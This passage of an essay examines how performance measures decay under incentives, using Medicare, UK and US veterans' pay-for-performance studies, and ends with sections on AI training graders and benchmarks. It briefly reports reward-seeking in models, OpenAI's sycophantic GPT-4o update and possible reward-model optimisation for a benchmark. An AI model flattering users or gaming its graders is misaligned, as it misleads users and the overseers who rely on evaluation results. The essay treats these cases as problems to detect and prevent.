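*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) urges developers to audit checkpoints during training as well as finished models. Outside researchers usually can't audit intermediate checkpoints, because companies rarely release them for their leading models. They can repeat the paper's experiment on open models such as gpt-oss-120b, but they need OpenAI's cooperation for o3.

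## What can be done with a measure that has decayed?

Once a check shows that a measure has lost validity, the people who run it have five main options. Which one makes sense depends on why the measure decayed.

| Option | Most useful when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retire it | Everyone has really improved and will keep performing well without it | Performance falls and nobody notices |
| Replace it | People have learned to game it, or the work has changed | Old and new scores aren't comparable |
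| Rotate several measures | People can learn to game each one, but slowly | Long-term trends become uncertain |
| Lower the stakes | People are gaming the measure or withholding results | They also put less effort into the real work |
| Keep it as a minimum standard | Real improvement or selection has bunched scores near the top | Nobody gains by doing better than the minimum |

The Dutch police needed a new measure because crime had changed, and changing the stakes attached to the old one would not have corrected the count. A minimum standard doesn't help against gaming, because those who game the measure will meet the standard.

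### How Medicare caps and removes measures

Medicare lowers the stakes attached to a measure before retiring it. Its Merit-based Incentive Payment System adjusts clinicians' payments according to their quality scores. Most measures earn up to 10 points, depending on how a clinician's result compares with past results. The regulation, as published on FindLaw, caps a measure at 7 points from the second consecutive year it is topped out. The cap took effect with payments for 2021 and does not apply to measures in the CMS Web Interface reporting system.

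Clinicians often have some choice of which measures to report, and the cap on points gives them less reason to choose ones on which nearly everyone does well. It also stops tiny differences at the top from affecting pay. If results of 98%, 99% and 100% would have earned 7, 8.5 and 10 points, all three now earn 7. But a clinician at 96% might still earn only 4, so small differences lower down matter as much as before.

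CMS may remove a measure after three consecutive topped-out years, according to AdvancedMD, a software company. CMS announces its decisions in yearly rules, and its *2026 Quality Payment Program Final Rule Fact Sheet and Policy Comparison Table* (2025) lists the measures it is removing in an appendix. Some specialists have few measures to choose from, so a cap or a removal can leave them with little chance to score well. For this reason, CMS is applying more generous benchmarks to 19 topped-out measures for 2026, according to the reporting company MDinteractive.

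### What happened when the payments stopped

Retiring a topped-out measure is safe only if clinicians keep doing the work it measured. The UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework, which in 2004 began paying general practices for meeting quality indicators, has provided several tests of this.

*Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) used the records of 2,819 English practices from 2010 to 2017 to compare 12 indicators that lost their payments in 2014 with 6 that kept them. Recorded performance fell on all 12 within a year and barely changed on the other 6. The share of patients with high blood pressure who had a record of lifestyle advice fell by 62.3 percentage points. Thyroid testing for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points, and cholesterol control in heart disease fell by 10.7.

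The largest fall is the weakest evidence that care changed, because doctors may have kept giving advice but stopped recording it. Laboratory results enter the record automatically, so the fall in thyroid testing almost certainly means that practices ordered fewer tests. The cholesterol figure is harder to interpret because the payment scheme counted a patient with no recorded result as uncontrolled, so fewer tests could lower the figure even if nobody's cholesterol rose.

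US veterans' hospitals had a very different experience. *Sustainability of Quality Improvement Following Removal of Pay-for-Performance Incentives*, by Benzer, Young and colleagues, covers 128 hospitals that lost bonuses for seven measures between 2007 and 2009. The table gives the average percentage of patients who received the recommended care.

| Measure | First quarter with bonus | Last quarter with bonus | First quarter without | Last quarter without |
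|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist involved promptly | 74 | 94 | 90 | 91 |
| Heart-damage blood test back within an hour | 74 | 96 | 94 | 92 |
| Diagnostic catheterization | 91 | 95 | 94 | 93 |
| Recommended heart failure drug | 89 | 92 | 90 | 89 |
| Advice on monitoring weight | 80 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Prompt antibiotic for pneumonia | 64 | 82 | 81 | 85 |
| Pneumococcal immunization | 85 | 92 | 89 | 92 |

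Benzer and colleagues found no significant decline between the first and last quarters without the bonus, and concluded that the hospitals had sustained their performance. This slightly overstates the result, because the comparison excludes any drop when the bonus was removed. All seven measures were lower in the first quarter without the bonus than in the last quarter with it, by 2 points on average. That drop is small beside the English falls, and could reflect an end-of-year effort that fades every year.

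A second study of veterans' care, by Hysong and colleagues, had a similar result. *Discontinuation of performance-based financing in primary health care* reports that the study's outpatient measures stayed stable or improved after incentives ended. Results also differ within America, however. When the Californian health organization Kaiser Permanente stopped paying incentives for two kinds of screening, screening rates fell by 3.1% a year for diabetic eye disease and 1.6% a year for cervical cancer.

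### Why did the hospitals hold up better?

One possible reason is that the veterans' hospitals still measured and reported performance after the bonuses ended. But measurement alone can't be enough, because performance fell in Scotland, which abolished its whole payment scheme in 2016 and kept collecting national data for three years. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) found that 12 of 16 indicators fell relative to England within a year. After three years, blood pressure control among patients with hypertension was 13.7 points worse relative to England.

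The money also went to different people. The veterans' bonuses went to regional and hospital managers, who could change how a whole hospital worked and decide whether to share the bonus with clinicians. British practices are mostly small businesses owned by doctors, and the scheme originally supplied 20–25% of their income. Once the payments stopped, a practice that had hired a nurse to do the extra checks might no longer be able to afford one, whereas a hospital that had changed its standard procedure for chest pain had less reason to change it back. This seems the most plausible explanation, but the veterans' study had no comparison group, so a general improvement in hospital care could have hidden some of the loss.

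An overlapping measure can also protect performance after an indicator is dropped. Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues (2014), in *Withdrawing performance indicators*, studied eight indicators that the UK scheme dropped in 2006 and 2011, six of them because scores had reached a ceiling. They found that performance mostly stayed stable. Practices kept checking the blood pressure of 92–94% of patients with heart disease, diabetes or stroke. But the scheme still paid them for controlling those patients' blood pressure, and they had to check it to show that it was controlled.

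A high score does not show that a measure is no longer needed. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) combined results for 31 withdrawn indicators and found a median fall of 10.7 points after one year and 12.8 after three, compared with earlier trends. The size of an indicator's fall was not correlated with its level before withdrawal, and the kind of work mattered much more. After three years, the median fall was 46.1 points for complex processes such as diabetic foot screening, but 2.8 for treatments such as flu immunisation.

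Payments for a topped-out measure may still be holding performance up, and no one can tell from the scores while the payments continue. *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?*, an interview about the English study, recommends withdrawing payments from randomly chosen practices. This would allow a fair comparison with practices that are still paid before anyone retires the measure everywhere, provided someone keeps measuring both groups. CMS already monitors and publishes measures that it has removed from its ratings of private Medicare plans, although they no longer affect bonuses or appear on the website where people choose a plan (Reid, Kommareddi and colleagues, 2021, *Does Removing Financial Incentives Lead to Declines in Performance?*).

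### Several measures that keep changing

Meyer and Gupta proposed preventing decay instead of repairing one measure after another. As van Thiel and Leeuw describe it, an organization should use multiple measures that are uncorrelated, vary over time and remain comparable. Using several measures leaves less of the work unmeasured. If they are uncorrelated, each adds information, and a trick that raises one is less likely to raise the others. Changing the measures gives people less time to learn such tricks. Keeping them comparable lets managers track progress over time and compare units.

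The last two requirements conflict. Suppose a health service uses six measures and replaces two of them every year. Any two consecutive years share four measures, but after three years none of the original six is left. The service can still estimate a ten-year trend by adding up the yearly changes on the shared measures. If each yearly change has an independent standard error of 1 point, the ten-year total has a standard error of √10, or about 3.2 points. Gaming does more damage, because people have had time to learn how to game the shared measures. If it inflates each yearly change by 1 point, the ten-year total will be 10 points too high.

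Neal's proposal for schools avoids most of this conflict by using a different measure for each purpose. The service could rotate the measures that affect pay and track the long-term trend with a fixed measure that has no consequences for anyone.

More measures also mean more work. Van Thiel and Leeuw warn that too much pressure from measurement can cause the paradox just as too few measures can. Meyer suggests that about six would be ideal for a firm, but finds that large firms commonly track fifty or sixty at the top level.

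Uncorrelated measures are also hard to combine. If clinic A scores 80 for waiting times and 60 for patient satisfaction, and clinic B scores 60 and 80, whoever sets the weights decides which clinic ranks higher. Global Financial Services, the bank whose staff gamed its bonus formula, had this problem when it later let supervisors set the weights by judgement.

Ittner, Larcker and Meyer later studied the bank. According to a summary by Martin, an accounting professor, they found that supervisors ignored some of the official measures, considered things that weren't on the list, and changed their criteria from one period to the next. Supervisors also didn't give more weight to the non-financial measures that best predicted financial results, although predicting those results was the main reason for having such measures. Their use of judgement had made the bonus harder to calculate in advance,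 but also harder to defend. Staff complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the system.

Meyer's own solution was to measure smaller units. In a chapter of Neely's book, Meyer describes how the bank counted more than 400 types of transaction for over 100,000 customers, calculated what each type cost, and estimated the revenue it brought in. These figures could help a bank decide which services to offer, but paying staff by the revenue estimates would bring back the problem of fitted scores. If profitable customers happen to request many account statements, the model may attribute the revenue to the statements, and staff could then earn more by persuading everyone to request them.

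### Old tests and reserve graders in AI

AI developers can keep a saturated measure more easily than a health service can. Suppose a rubric gives a point for not flattering the user, and all eight answers in a GRPO group earn it. The point then has no effect on training. If an answer in a later group flatters the user, it loses the point and training discourages it. Dropping the criterion because every answer passes would remove that protection. OpenAI believes it weakened a similar protection in its sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025.

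This works best when the check is accurate. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of good answers, about 8% of groups of eight good answers will contain at least one false failure. When the other scores in the group are tied, GRPO can turn that error into a strong training signal.

Old tests are also useful as regression checks, to see whether a new version has lost an ability that earlier versions had. Saturated tests are particularly good for this. On 500 questions, a fall from 98% to 95% is about 2.6 standard errors if the two results are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A fall from 50% to 47% on a harder test of the same length is less than one standard error. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised to add to its release process in 2025 serve this purpose. They don't need to rank models, because a good model should pass them every time.

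Once a test has decayed, developers need a new one to rank models, and running both for a while preserves some comparability. When Malik and colleagues introduced RewardBench 2 in 2025, a comparison of reward models' scores on the two versions also revealed possible optimisation for the original. Epoch AI's revised FrontierMath problems will also need a successor to rank models, because one model has now solved nearly all of them. Replacing a training rubric is less urgent, since Gandhi and colleagues gained little from new criteria alone in their 2026 experiment.

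A developer can also train against one grader, choose checkpoints with another and reserve a third for the release decision. Shang and colleagues kept ArmoRM out of training in this way in their 2026 experiments. A reserved grader becomes less useful each time the developer acts on its results. Suppose a bad model has a 10% chance of passing the final check by luck. If the developer keeps making small changes and trying again, the chance that a bad model passes within five independent attempts is 41%. Developers should therefore limit the number of attempts and record them all.

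### Secrecy and accountability

Reserve graders and rotating questions work only if the people or models being judged can't prepare for them. But secrecy hurts people whose pay or reputation depends on the result, because they can't work on weaknesses they don't know about or challenge a faulty rule. Researchers could show that the Dutch police indicator was unfair because they knew how it counted crimes; if the formula had been secret, the police would have known only that their score was falling.

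Secrecy can also make gaming more harmful if only some people learn the rule. In the earlier clinic example, the ranking held when every clinic inflated its scores, but not when only half did. An open rule that everyone games equally can be more informative than a secret one that insiders have worked out. The Nairobi experiment suggests that some rules can be made public with little loss if their designers allow in advance for how people will respond.

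A reasonable compromise is to publish what a measure is meant to assess, how it affects pay or rankings, and how to appeal, but keep the next set of questions or cases secret. The Dutch finance ministry advised other ministries to let agencies explain the causes of a failure, especially where their performance can't be expressed in numbers. Explanations and appeals let people contest a result without seeing the next test.

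Secrecy raises fewer problems inside an AI company, because the company can train a policy without revealing which grader will score it next. Public benchmarks affect companies' reputations and customers' choices, so secrecy is a bigger problem there. The body that runs a benchmark can keep current questions private but publish its scoring rules and the number of attempts each company has made. It can also publish retired questions, so that outsiders can check whether the old scores were fair.
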